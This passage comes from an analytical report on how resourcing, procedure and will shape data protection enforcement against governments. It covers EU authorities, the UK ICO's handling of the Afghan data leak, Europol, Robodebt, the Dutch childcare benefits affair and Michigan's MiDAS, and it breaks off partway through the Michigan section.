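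The 2024 figures must have been plans, since the Board adopted the document before the year began. Ireland came close to its plan. Kroet reported for Euronews that the Irish authority grew from 213 people in early 2024 to 251 by the start of 2025 (*Irish privacy watchdog seeks extra funding to handle expanded role*).

Few authorities thought the increases were enough. Three told the Board in a survey that they had enough staff, money and equipment, and another two said they had enough staff and money. Twenty said they lacked funds, and 23 said they lacked staff. One reason is that their duties have grown too. Offices that already had a backlog now also supervise border databases, online platforms and, in some countries, parts of the AI Act.

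Twenty authorities told the Board how long they took on average to close a complaint. The averages ranged from 2 months in Spain to 18 in Romania, with Ireland at 5.5. These figures leave out complaints that are still open, so an authority that settles easy cases in weeks and leaves hard ones unresolved can report a short average for years.

The campaigners' own cases have fared much worse. noyb's *5 Years of the GDPR* (2023) covered more than 800 cases, of which about 86 per cent had no decision and more than 58 per cent had waited over 18 months. noyb also said the Irish authority took more than ten years and three rounds of litigation to reach a first decision in a dispute with Meta, which ended in a €1.2 billion fine. noyb's cases aren't typical, because it often takes on large companies over contested points of law. But a complaint about a ministry's benefits agent would probably resemble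 these cases more than a quarrel between neighbours.

Ireland's data protection authority resolved 10,510 cases in 2024 but received 11,091 new ones, according to Kroet, so its backlog grew by 581. If the authority took cases strictly in order and kept to that year's pace, someone who complained at the end of the year would wait about 20 days longer than someone who complained at the beginning. Five such years would add more than three months to the wait.

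The authority needed to close only 5.5 per cent more cases to keep up, and its staff grew by 18 per cent during the year. If new recruits work as fast as their colleagues and complaints stay level, the backlog should shrink. However, a staff member at another authority told FRA that complaints there had risen by 37 per cent in a year. The same rise in Ireland would bring about 15,200 new cases. With 18 per cent more output, the Irish authority would close about 12,400, and the annual shortfall would grow to about 2,800.

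### Why so few cases end in a fine

Authorities can close a case without changing how anybody handles data. noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025) calculated from the Board's statistics that 1.3 per cent of cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine, counting both complaints and own-initiative investigations. The rate ranged from 0.03 per cent in the Netherlands to 6.84 per cent in Slovakia. Max Schrems, who chairs noyb, argued that the authorities had all the means they needed but lacked motivation.

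noyb supported the emphasis on fines with a survey of data protection professionals. About 67 per cent said that a decision against their own company that included a fine would push its managers towards compliance, and nearly 62 per cent said the same of fines against other organisations. This is evidence about companies. A fine on a ministry moves money from one public account to another, and Britain's regulator has preferred to reprimand public bodies.

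The fine rate is a poor measure of enforcement, though, because it counts every complaint, whether or not it might deserve a fine. One official told FRA that most cases were disputes between two private individuals, and others described complaints that were petty or repetitive. If an authority makes it easier to complain, it will receive more of these complaints and its fine rate will fall, even if it is no more lenient than before.

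The noyb rate also excludes what an authority achieves without fines. DPAs can issue reprimands, order an organisation to release or delete someone's data, and ban a use of data. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on data rights, found that fines had usually been small compared with the effects of breaking the law, and suggested that the power to suspend operations could make enforcement more effective. Kroet reported that in 2024 the Irish authority ordered Meta to halt an AI tool because of concerns about its training data. An order like that protects far more people than a typical fine.

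The figure also leaves out amicable settlements. According to FRA, Ireland, Luxembourg, Hungary and Austria had each resolved several hundred complaints by settlement, while half of the member states had never used settlements. For somebody who only wants a copy of their file, a settlement that provides it within a month may be better than a fine in three years. But the settlement does less for other people in the same position if the organisation changes nothing else.

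National law also affects the rate. Danish authorities must leave GDPR fines to the courts, and the Czech authority cannot fine public bodies. Slovenia's authority was already operating when the GDPR took effect, but it could not impose fines under the regulation for five years, until Slovenia passed the necessary law in 2023. It did issue some fines under an older statute during that time.

The number of fines also does not show how large they were. *Clarity in action*, the EDPB's report for 2025, listed 542 fines in Slovakia, averaging about €865, and four in Ireland, averaging about €133 million. The authorities imposed 2,161 fines that year, worth about €1.15 billion. Nearly nine-tenths of the money came from Ireland and France, both of which noyb had ranked near the bottom.

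noyb drew a comparison with speeding, noting that Spain issued 3.7 million speeding tickets in 2022 but only 378 data protection fines on 15,128 complaints. The comparison is unfair in one respect, since a camera can prove speeding in an instant, while an authority may need months to establish who used which data and why. It is fairer for simple breaches, such as a company that ignores a request for someone's file, and noyb said authorities could deal with those quickly and in a standard way.

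### Lack of resources or lack of will

The Dutch authority is noyb's best evidence that a lack of money isn't the problem. Its budget rose by 62 per cent between 2020 and 2024, but its fines did not rise significantly. In 2023 it had a budget of almost €37 million and imposed €1.98 million in fines. Such a large budget increase with no visible change in enforcement needs explaining, although collecting less in fines than the budget is not itself a failure, because a regulator that persuaded everyone to obey the law would collect nothing.

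The timing explains part of it. The Board's figures show 184 Dutch staff in 2020, about 173 in both 2021 and 2022, 208 in 2023 and a planned 260 for 2024. Most of the new staff therefore arrived during or after the last year of noyb's fine data, and could hardly have completed a major investigation before the data ended. If resources were the main obstacle, the number of fines should have risen later. In 2025 the Netherlands issued four fines totalling €1.2 million, less than the 2023 total. This supports noyb's argument better than its original comparison did, although some large investigations may still be under way.

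Authorities with faster-growing budgets do not fine more often either. Between 2020 and 2024, budgets grew by an average of 51 per cent at the five authorities with the highest fine rates in noyb's analysis, and by 56 per cent at the six with the lowest. Greece had the fourth-highest fine rate even though its budget was cut. The comparison covers only 11 countries from the two ends of a ranking, and a large increase may just mean that an authority started with a very small budget.

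A better test is to count all decisions in which an authority used its corrective powers, including reprimands and orders. This can be done with the Board's data for ten of the larger authorities in 2022.

| Country | Staff, 2022 | Decisions using corrective powers, 2022 | Decisions per 10 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 218 | 774 | 36 |
| Bulgaria | 75 | 258 | 34 |
| Germany (all authorities) | 1,046 | 3,261 | 31 |
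| Italy | 148 | 222 | 15 |
| Hungary | 123 | 170 | 14 |
| France | 270 | 178 | 7 |
| Sweden | 105 | 67 | 6 |
| Poland | 259 | 36 | 1.4 |
| Netherlands | 174 | 17 | 1.0 |
| Czech Republic | 107 | 8 | 0.7 |

Spain's authority took about 36 times as many decisions per employee as the Dutch one. Part of the difference must come from how each country counts decisions and what kinds of case it takes. A two-year investigation of a national welfare database and a reprimand to a corner shop each count as one decision in the table. Still, staff numbers can't be the reason Poland's authority, which had more staff than Spain's, took fewer than a twentieth as many decisions. The Dutch fine rate was low, and the Dutch authority didn't issue many other orders either.

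Procedure also matters, so the differences between these authorities that headcount doesn't explain need not come from a lack of will. noyb has complained that authorities in France and Sweden do not treat the complainant as a party to the case, and that complainants in Poland must travel to Warsaw to photograph their own file. Rules like these discourage people from pursuing a complaint and can make it easier for an authority to close one without a ruling.

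It is also hard to tell a lack of money from a lack of will. A large company can appeal a fine for years, and authorities told FRA that defending their decisions in court was expensive. An authority with few lawyers might issue a reprimand to avoid a court case it can't afford, which would look like timidity from outside. At two authorities, FRA found that legal officers said they couldn't start certain investigations for lack of resources, while their managers said resources were sufficient. The managers may not have known about the investigations their staff hadn't started, or they may have had the money and preferred to spend it on something else.

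Ireland offers stronger evidence about whether regulators are willing to enforce the law. According to noyb, its two biggest cases against Meta had to go to the Board before the Irish authority imposed fines of almost €1.6 billion. With more staff, the authority might have made the same decisions sooner but just as reluctantly. noyb has an interest in presenting its opponents as unwilling, but recruitment alone won't fix a regulator that acts only after its peers overrule it.

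The authorities view their record more favorably. In its 2023 report the Board called the GDPR's first five and a half years successful, said that authorities used their powers "whenever appropriate", and saw no need to amend the law. It pointed to greater public awareness of data rights and to 40 sets of guidelines and recommendations. In 2022 the 24 authorities that supplied complete figures used corrective powers in about 6,700 decisions. The Board also reported that authorities had opened a significant number of investigations on their own initiative since 2018, so the pressure of complaints has reduced this work but not ended it.

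Both explanations seem partly right. Shortages help explain why authorities give up inspections and technical work when complaints rise, but much of the difference between countries comes from law, procedure and leadership. A precondition that measured only budgets and posts would miss those factors. The Dutch authority would have met a budget requirement by 2024, but that would not have shown how often it had ordered a public agency to change anything.

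### Complaints and AI tools in 2025

AI has begun to add to the workload of the bodies meant to supervise it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, rejected 2,725 complaints in 2025 as inadmissible or outside its mandate. That was almost five times the 2024 figure of 555, according to the EDPS's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Admissible complaints rose much less, from 108 to 133.

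The EDPS linked the surge to automated and AI-based tools that may direct people to the wrong authority. It published no breakdown to confirm this, but the misdirected complaints are consistent with that explanation. Most concerned companies, national authorities or international organisations, and a chatbot could easily refer such complaints to the EDPS because its name contains "European" and "Data Protection".

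The EDPS answered every one of them. If each reply took 15 minutes, the total would be about 680 hours, or roughly five months of one person's working time. That is a nuisance for an office that can reject such complaints with a standard letter. AI-drafted complaints could take a national DPA longer to handle, because many would fall within its mandate and they might be longer and better argued than complaints people write themselves. Some would also be justified complaints from people who could not have written to a regulator without help.

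The EDPS's backlog of admissible cases was the more serious problem. It concluded 79 in 2025 and had 180 open at the end of the year, more than two years' work at that pace. In February it closed own-initiative investigations into how EU institutions transferred data abroad through Microsoft and Amazon cloud services. It attributed the decision partly to limited resources and competing priorities and partly to a related court case, and said it might reopen the investigations.

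Some authorities have found ways to handle complaints with fewer resources. FRA reported that Spain's DPA uses automated procedures to sort complaints by severity, and that both Spain's and Portugal's DPAs accept online complaints only through a form that requires a digital identity. The form reduces the time staff spend asking for missing information, although it may deter people who struggle with computers. Several authorities group similar complaints and investigate them together, which is how an authority might notice that hundreds of refused benefit claims share one cause.

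Denmark's DPA uses data from past complaints and security breaches to choose whom to inspect. An interviewee pointed out that an organisation that reports many breaches may just be good at reporting them. It might be more interesting, the interviewee said, to supervise "those who we never hear from". A benefits agency with no complaints about its fraud score would be a good candidate for inspection.

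Authorities can also share scarce experts. In October 2025 the EDPB ran a training camp on AI and AI auditing for 50 people from 24 countries. That year, 32 authorities also jointly checked how 764 organisations, including public bodies, handle requests to delete personal data. Joint work like this lets a small authority use methods it couldn't develop alone. But the head of the EDPB's secretariat said that staffing no longer matched the EDPB's needs, despite an increase for 2026.

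### How far the evidence goes

A regulator's staff have a reason to say that it needs more money, so interviews and self-assessments overstate shortages if staff use them to lobby. Some of what FRA heard is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't improve an authority's reputation. Officials admitted that they were breaking a legal duty to handle every complaint, or that they couldn't search a server. FRA also found gaps in money and staff in 2010 and 2014, so the shortages are unlikely to reflect just one bad year.

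FRA did not set out to measure enforcement as a whole, and the Board's figures come from the same authorities that FRA interviewed. The European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) drew on both. The shortage of resources described in all three is therefore largely the authorities' own assessment.

Case counts have a different weakness, since they depend on what authorities record and publish. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) used a public collection of 4,206 enforcement decisions from the GDPR's first five years, but the Board's members reported more corrective decisions than that in 2022 alone. Ranking countries by a public database may therefore measure how much their authorities publish rather than how much they enforce. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a study of misinformation laws around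 the world, similarly notes that the enforcement visible in its data may be concentrated in countries that are better at reporting it.

Academic research has concentrated on fines, which are easy to collect data on. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, found that fines were the most studied empirical topic in enforcement. *The GDPR Enforcement Fines at Glance* (2020) hypothesized that differences in authorities' resources are reflected in the fines they impose. *Priorities for more effective tech regulation* (2023) blamed a lack of money and technical expertise for the near absence of action on privacy problems that researchers had documented in mobile apps.

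To measure the effect of funding, a researcher would need to follow an authority through a large budget change while the law and the number of complaints stayed much the same. In Europe, all three changed together after 2018. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* found the same problem in South Korea, where police apprehended more people for spreading misinformation in 2024 after setting up a dedicated task force. South Korea also changed its laws that year, so the authors could not tell how much the extra capacity had contributed.

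The outcome measure would also need to be better than fines. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (2026) measured whether websites' cookie banners let visitors refuse, which anyone can observe. It compared this across countries with the number of cookie cases and the existence of official guidance. Outsiders can't check a fraud score in the same way, because the scoring runs on a ministry's computers and nothing appears on a public page.

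The evidence is weakest on whether oversight should come before deployment. Every EU country had a DPA before the GDPR applied, so there is no comparison group without one. The figures can't show how many people a better-staffed authority would have protected, or whether ministries would have behaved worse without an authority. They do show that a state could have formally met an oversight precondition in 2018, with an independent authority and a legal duty to fund it, and still had an understaffed regulator five years later.

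## What happens when a regulator supervises its own government

Even a well-staffed regulator is in an awkward position when it investigates a ministry, because the government sets its budget, usually picks its head and can ask parliament to rewrite the law it enforces, while a company can only lobby for such things. Governments can also dismiss overseers, as President Trump did at several US bodies in 2025, and ministries can classify the evidence.

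Fines are the best-known penalty, but when a ministry pays one, the money only moves between public accounts. If the treasury tops up the ministry's budget, nobody loses anything. Otherwise, the ministry has to find the money, perhaps by cutting a service used by the people whose data it mishandled.

Article 83(7) of the GDPR lets each country decide whether and how heavily its data protection authority may fine public bodies. Britain's authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), compared the rules in 30 countries in its *Post-implementation review annexes* (2024). Eleven of them, including Germany and Spain, set the maximum fine at zero for most public bodies. Ten cap fines at amounts ranging from 100,000 zloty (about €23,000) in Poland to €10 million in Greece. Eight have no special rule, including the Netherlands, which has fined its own tax authority. The position in Slovenia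 was unclear.

An authority that can't fine a ministry can still give it orders. Germany and Spain were among the countries with the most corrective decisions per employee in 2022, although those figures cover both public bodies and companies. Some countries penalise individuals instead. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, the authority can fine the responsible official but not the institution, and South Korea removes officials who deliberately leak personal data and cause serious harm. These penalties don't fall on taxpayers, but they give officials a reason to hide mistakes.

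### Britain's public sector approach

British law allows the ICO to fine public bodies. In June 2022 John Edwards, then the Information Commissioner, decided to fine them much less often. Under a two-year trial called the public sector approach, the ICO would rely on advice to senior officials and on reprimands, which are published findings of fault without legal force. Civil Service World's *Information Commissioner's Office reviews public sector approach* quoted an open letter in which Edwards doubted that large fines alone deter public bodies as effectively as they deter companies. A ministry has no shareholders who would lose money, and a fine can hurt the victims of a breach again by reducing the services they use. In *Statement on the public sector approach*, Edwards (2024) also wanted the ICO to join discussions early "instead of being on the outside looking in".

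There is some evidence for this view. The *Post-implementation review* (2024), in which the ICO's economists reviewed the trial, cites a comparison of workplace safety in Britain, Germany and France that found no link between frequent sanctions and fewer fatal accidents. It also cites a 1988 model by the economist Winston Harrington, in which bad publicity can make firms comply even when fines are low. But publicity can work only if the regulator finds breaches promptly and tells people about them.

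During the trial, the ICO issued about 77 reprimands, 54 per cent more than in the previous two years, and four-fifths of them went to public bodies. It fined four public bodies a total of £1.2 million, about 5 per cent of the £23.2 million that the reviewers estimated the fines could have reached under the old policy. The ICO made little use of enforcement notices, which are binding orders to fix a problem.

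The reviewers called the outcome neither a straightforward success nor a failure. Nearly half of the data protection officers they surveyed in central government reported new or improved procedures. One officer, who had received a reprimand, thought a department would pay a fine rather than fix the problem because paying is less work. But only 22 officers answered the final survey, and they worked for departments that would otherwise have faced larger fines.

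The trial also treated public bodies unequally. The ICO reduced fines across the whole public sector but gave the extra advice only to central government. Some data protection officers elsewhere, including in local councils, found it harder to argue for resources once the threat of a fine had receded. Some public bodies believed for a time that the ICO had stopped regulating them.

The ICO decided in December 2024 to keep its public sector approach. In the ICO's *Statement on the public sector approach from the Permanent Secretary of DSIT* (2024), the top official at the department responsible for the ICO welcomed the results on behalf of Whitehall's leaders. Their approval is weak evidence that the approach works, because departments would welcome smaller fines whether or not the advice was any good.

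### The leak of Afghan applicants' data

After the Taliban took power in 2021, thousands of Afghans who had worked with British forces applied to move to the UK. That autumn the Ministry of Defence exposed 265 applicants by sending group emails that let recipients see one another's addresses. The ICO fined the ministry £350,000 in December 2023. According to Inforrm, a media law blog, the ICO had halved the fine under the public sector approach, and the legal maximum was £8.7 million. The ministry spends more than £50 billion a year, so the fine equalled less than four minutes of its spending, and the maximum would have equalled about an hour and a half. These figures support Edwards's argument that fines do little to a department of that size.

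By then the ICO knew of a much worse leak. In February 2022 an official had emailed a spreadsheet to an outside contact without realising that it held hidden details of about 18,700 applicants. According to The Record's *UK privacy regulator has seen ‘collapse in enforcement activity,’ rights coalition says*, researchers later told a parliamentary committee that at least 49 people had been killed as a result. The ministry discovered the leak in August 2023 and told the ICO within days that something serious had happened. On 1 September the ministry obtained a super-injunction, a court order that forbids people to reveal even that the order exists.

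*How Exposed?*, an account of the case by the Cambridge law professor Erdos, traces what the ICO did next. On 5 December 2023, the same month as the £350,000 fine, a deputy commissioner decided that the ICO was not in a position to investigate the spreadsheet leak independently. In June 2024 the same official decided to take no further action. Nobody at the ICO recorded either decision at the time, and the public learned of the leak only when the injunction ended in July 2025.

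Edwards defended the decision before MPs in October 2025, in a hearing published as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Information and data security across government* (2025). The ICO already knew how the leak had happened, Edwards argued, and the ministry had commissioned its own review. A formal investigation could have taken years and got in the way of protecting the people at risk. Much of the material was top secret, and few ICO staff had the clearance to see it. Edwards took responsibility for that shortage, having heard about it from the intelligence services in about 2022, but did not think it had changed the outcome: "If we had had plenty of DV staff, would we have investigated? No." (DV, or developed vetting, is a high level of security clearance.)

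Kit Malthouse, an MP on the committee, objected that an investigation is also a deterrent, because an organisation that has been through one will try to avoid another. He also asked how the ICO could check what the ministry told it. Edwards replied that every investigation consists of asking questions and receiving answers, but conceded that a formal one would have let the ICO demand documents and inspect premises. According to Erdos, the ministry took more than three months to answer questions the ICO asked in June 2024. The injunction expressly left the ICO free to act in private, and the ICO's own memorandum described the material's classification as an additional difficulty in handling it rather than a bar.

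The ICO had also called the spreadsheet leak a one-off. But by August 2025 the unit that handled Afghan applications had recorded 49 data breaches, seven of them serious enough to report to the ICO, according to a parliamentary report summarised by EIN, an immigration law site. If the ICO had examined the unit's working practices itself, it might have found that pattern while the unit was still processing applications.

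Edwards did not think the public sector approach was going well enough either. After the injunction ended, Edwards wrote to ministers pressing them to do more and citing a memorandum of understanding in which the government had promised to raise standards. The ICO later corrected the letter, which appears in its *2022 Ministry of Defence Data Breach* (2025), because the government had never put the commitment in a memorandum. The ICO had therefore given up most of its fines in return for a promise it could not enforce.

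### Whether fewer fines led to more breaches

In November 2025 more than 70 organisations, academics and data protection specialists asked the committee to open an inquiry into the ICO. Their letter, published in Statewatch's *Inquiry needed over lack of enforcement against "egregious and repeated data breaches"* (2025), described a collapse in enforcement and a "strong correlation" between the lack of formal action and a surge in breaches. They cited the ICO's own review, which found that after the approach began, public bodies reported 11 per cent more breaches per quarter and complaints about those bodies rose by 8 per cent.

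The signatories had good evidence that enforcement had fallen. Erdos found that in 2024–25 the ICO carried out 43 investigations under the UK's version of the GDPR, 85 per cent fewer than the year before, and issued no enforcement notices under it. The ICO fined more organisations in 2025, but a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, *Cyber enforcement* (2026), listed five companies and a charity, and no public bodies.

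The link to breaches is much weaker. The rise in complaints was small enough to be chance, even by a lenient statistical test. The rise in breach reports was statistically significant, but it varied by sector.

| Sector | Breaches reported, year before the trial | First year | Second year | Change over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central government | 220 | 169 | 200 | −9% |
| Education and childcare | 1,367 | 1,426 | 1,718 | +26% |
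| Health | 1,761 | 1,855 | 2,216 | +26% |
| Local government | 895 | 957 | 1,128 | +26% |
| Justice | 136 | 171 | 213 | +57% |
| All, including regulators | 4,415 | 4,622 | 5,512 | +25% |

Reports fell only in central government, the one sector that received the extra advice. The decline at the Crown Prosecution Service is probably enough to account for the whole fall of 20 between the year before the trial and the second year. It reported 37 breaches in 2021, 21 in 2022, one in 2023 and none in the first half of 2024. The fall is therefore weak evidence that lighter fines do harm unless advice comes with them.

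The rise elsewhere also doesn't show that smaller fines made public bodies careless. Criminals may have attacked them more often, or staff may have become better at noticing breaches. Organisations may also report more of their breaches when they are less afraid of a fine, which would raise the number even if breaches were no more common. The figures have no comparison group, such as companies that still faced full fines over the same years. The leak that prompted the letter happened four months before the approach began, so the approach can't have caused it.

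The same gaps prevent the ICO from showing that its approach worked. A better study would compare British public bodies with similar organisations that still faced ordinary fines, and measure data handling through surprise inspections rather than reports. The existing data can't show whether fines deter ministries, so the argument against the ICO depends on what it did in particular cases.

### Parliament and the new Information Commission

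The committee was already investigating data security across government. In February 2026 it questioned ministers about whether they had carried out the recommendations of an earlier security review. The Independent reported that Dan Jarvis, the security minister, called the Afghan leak "a big wake-up call". That session examined the government's handling of data, whereas the inquiry requested in the letter was into the regulator.

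The Defence Committee's July 2026 report, *Shifting heaven and earth?*, was harsher. According to Markson's *MoD Afghan data breach was a 'foreseeable systemic failure', MPs find* (2026), the committee blamed unsuitable tools, poor training and weak accountability inside the ministry, and found that secrecy had made the response harder to challenge from outside. Its conclusion that the failure was systemic undercuts the ICO's reason for leaving the matter to the ministry.

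Edwards resigned in June 2026 after an investigation into workplace conduct, unrelated to enforcement. A new board took over in September as the ICO became the Information Commission. In November the government launched an independent review of the Commission's culture and governance (Nandy, 2026, *Launch of the Independent Review of Culture, Accountability and Governance*). The review will also examine the Commission's relationship with its sponsoring department. Lisa Nandy, who heads that department, chose the reviewer, a senior barrister who is independent of both bodies under the review's terms.

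The reorganised regulator still issues reprimands, but it has also used a binding order. In October 2026 it issued both a reprimand and an enforcement notice to London's Metropolitan Police over privacy failings linked to an outside company's platform (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Reprimands Met Over Third-Party Data Leak*).

Another case bears more directly on whether oversight should come first. In October 2024 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, replaced its border watchlist system with a new one called Helios. Under the old system, a dedicated team corrected mistakes in real time. Helios went live with no dedicated way to report a mistake, according to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026). In the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which could no longer change the records. The Home Office also told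 staff to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it almost impossible to identify the record that needed correcting. As a result, border officers wrongly detained people for extra checks. The Home Office set up a temporary reporting system more than a year after the launch, and the ICO issued its reprimand a year after that.

An inspector could have found this fault before the launch, without knowing how the software worked, by asking an officer to correct a false entry. A tiered precondition would have given somebody outside the Home Office the chance to ask. But a rule requiring only that a regulator exist would have let Helios go ahead, because the regulator already existed and had the necessary powers in 2024.

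### The Europol deletion order

The EDPS, the EU institutions' own supervisor, was firmer with Europol, the EU's police agency. National police forces send Europol very large datasets to analyse, which include information about many people with no known link to crime. The law allowed Europol to process data only about certain groups, such as suspects, witnesses and victims. The EDPS opened an inquiry on its own initiative in 2019 and formally admonished Europol in 2020. In January 2022, after Europol had still not set a suitable time limit for sorting the data, the EDPS gave it six months to sort each new dataset and told it to delete data about anyone it had not linked to crime by then. It gave Europol 12 months to deal with the data it already held.

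The EU changed the law before those 12 months were over. An amended Europol regulation took effect in June 2022 and gave the agency up to 18 months to sort a dataset, or up to three years in some cases. It also let Europol keep using the older data covered by the order if the authorities that had supplied the data asked it to.

In September 2022, the EDPS asked the EU's General Court to annul the provisions on older data. It argued that they threatened its independence by retroactively legalising what it had ordered Europol to stop. A year later, the court dismissed the case as inadmissible because the provisions did not directly concern the EDPS in the sense that EU law requires. It therefore did not rule on whether legislators may override a regulator's order in this way. The EDPS appealed to the Court of Justice, but an appeal does not suspend the law.

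Legislators need to be able to overrule a regulator. Police may need more than six months to sort millions of seized messages, and elected politicians are better placed than a data protection official to weigh that need against privacy. The objection is strongest to the provisions on older data, because a ministry that expects legislators to excuse past breaches has less reason to obey an order while it lobbies for a new law.

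### What more staff would and would not fix

Extra investigators might have helped the ICO act faster. It took more than two years to fine the Ministry of Defence for the group emails, and it reprimanded the Home Office more than two years after Helios went live. Staff with high security clearance could also have examined the Afghan unit's files. A regulator of government AI will need such staff too, to inspect systems used by the police, the armed forces or the intelligence services.

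But Edwards told MPs that the ICO would not have investigated even with those people, and no evidence has emerged that a minister ordered it to hold back. Formal independence protects a regulator from instructions but doesn't oblige it to act. A legal duty could, for example by requiring it to investigate any breach that endangers life or record its reasons for not doing so. A court could then review those reasons, and the regulator could keep any secret ones in a secure file. Such a duty would cost little, though a cautious regulator might respond by writing long justifications instead of investigating.

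In the Europol case, the EDPS had already investigated and issued its order, so hiring more staff would not have changed the outcome. The EDPS had no right to have a court examine the law that overrode the order. Legislators could give regulators that right and keep existing orders in force until the court decides. In a country like Britain, where parliament can repeal any earlier law, a government with a majority could still remove these protections, but it would have to do so in public.

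## Case reports of automated government decisions that went wrong

The ICO and the EDPS mostly dealt with personal data that had leaked or been kept too long by an agency. In the best-known failures of automated government, agencies used data to take money from people who owed little or nothing. Such cases in the Netherlands, Australia and Michigan led to inquiries, audits and court rulings, which show who was responsible for oversight and what they did.

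None of these systems used today's advanced AI. The Australian one spread a person's income evenly over a period, the Michigan one applied programmed rules to records that didn't match, and the Dutch one sorted applications by risk. They would have been easier for an inspector to check than an AI agent would be.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare. Its software rated applications by risk, and staff examined those it flagged. According to Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, the authority used data on dual nationality in this automatic rating and in its search for organised fraud, though it didn't need the data for either. Staff then stopped payments and demanded money back, often a whole year's allowance over a small gap in the paperwork. Until 2019, the highest administrative court accepted that the law required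 repayment in full.

DutchNews' *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021) dated the affair from 2004 to 2019 and put the number of families in the thousands. Two national overseers could have looked into it: the National Ombudsman and the Data Protection Authority (DPA). The Ombudsman handled complaints, and in 2017 it criticised the treatment of about 230 families and recommended compensation, but it could not compel the tax authority to pay.

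Parents' lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament kept pursuing the matter until a parliamentary commission held public hearings. The commission called the outcome an "unprecedented injustice", and Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned in January 2021. Compensation has since cost billions of euros.

The DPA published its findings in July 2020. The tax authority should have deleted its records of Dutch citizens' second nationality in 2014, but in May 2018 it still held them for more than 1.4 million people, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). In December 2021 the DPA fined the authority €2.75 million. The law firm Pinsent Masons, in *Dutch tax authority handed record fine for discriminatory data processing*, noted that DPA policy normally limits fines to €1 million per breach, but the DPA set the policy aside because this breach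 was so severe.

In April 2022, the tax authority received a larger fine of €3.7 million over its blacklist of 270,000 people it suspected of fraud, or about €14 for each person listed. Associated Press' *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reported that the authority had kept the list for more than six years and often wrongly labelled people as fraudsters.

### Robodebt in Australia

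Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed only what each employer had paid over a longer period. Under the scheme later known as Robodebt, the Department of Human Services divided that total evenly across the fortnights in the period. Suppose a casual worker is employed by one company for a year of 26 fortnights, earns A$2,000 in 13 of them and nothing in the rest, and claims benefits only when there is no work. The A$26,000 total averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The worker correctly reported no income for the 13 fortnights on benefits, but the average makes it look as if they hid A$13,000.

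People could correct the figures online if they had the payslips. If they didn't reply to the department or left gaps, the system used the average. In a 2015 pilot, about 60 per cent didn't reply.

According to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, the department had previously found about 300,000 mismatches a year and investigated the 20,000 that looked most serious. Under the new scheme, it expected to make about 783,000 interventions in 2016–17. It saved labour partly by leaving the people under suspicion to find records that it had previously requested from employers.

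Officials knew of the fault in Robodebt before the scheme began. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) describes the findings of a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that debts calculated by averaging income might not be consistent with the law. The same year, Human Services compared debts based on averages with those its staff worked out by hand, and just over 95 per cent differed. The proposal that went to cabinet did not mention averaging. Staff began applying the method manually in July 2015, and the online system followed a year later.

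On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt and told the department to recalculate the claimant's debt from fortnightly pay records. The department's lawyers saw no grounds for appeal, and the department accepted the result in that case but went on averaging other people's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so few people outside government knew that the department had lost.

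Meanwhile, the Ombudsman told the Parliament of Australia that it had received 331 complaints in five months, and in January 2017 it opened an investigation on its own initiative. When it asked about the scheme's legal basis, Social Services at first withheld the 2014 advice. A week later, Social Services sent that advice with a new opinion defending averaging, and falsely claimed that Human Services had adjusted the scheme to meet its concerns. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) concluded that a former deputy secretary at Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, or tried to. The commission did not refer the matter to prosecutors, because too little of the evidence was admissible in a criminal court.

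But deception only partly explains why the investigation failed. Glenn told the royal commission that he had still doubted the department's advice and should have referred the question to a tribunal, according to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023). His staff had drafted a passage questioning the scheme's legality, but the final report left it out. It accepted that the debts were accurate on the information the department had, and recommended clearer letters and more help for claimants.

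Two years later the next Ombudsman, Michael Manthorpe, drafted another section on legality for a follow-up report. The head of Human Services objected that the legal position was "not uncertain", and Manthorpe removed the section. Two weeks after that, government lawyers advised the department that a claimant suing over averaging had good prospects. In a press release about the final report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) welcomed "significant progress" on the earlier recommendations.

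Lawsuits by two claimants forced the government to get an opinion from the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser. In November 2019 it stopped raising debts based on averages alone. By then 416,000 people had received unlawful debts, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt a 'stain on Australia's soul'*. The government repaid A$751 million and cancelled debts worth A$1.76 billion. It had expected the scheme to save about A$4.8 billion, but the scheme cost A$565 million more than it brought in. The royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being pursued for debts under the scheme, and was confident that there had been other such deaths.

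Stopping in early 2017 would have spared many of these people. According to Glenn's figures, by the end of 2016 the department had investigated about 100,000 mismatches manually and sent debt notices to about 127,000 people under the online system. Even if all of these cases led to unlawful debts, nearly 190,000 other people must have received theirs later.

### MiDAS in Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). When records conflicted, for example over when someone had worked, MiDAS sent out a questionnaire and could then find the claimant guilty of fraud without an employee reviewing the case. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported that the system had led to fines of tens of thousands of dollars for innocent people.

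The state's Auditor General, who reports to the legislature, already watched the agency closely. In 2011, before MiDAS, the auditor estimated that overpayments and undetected fraud had cost taxpayers $260 million, a finding the agency disputed, according to Michigan Public (2011). This put pressure on the agency to catch more fraud but did not help people it might wrongly accuse.

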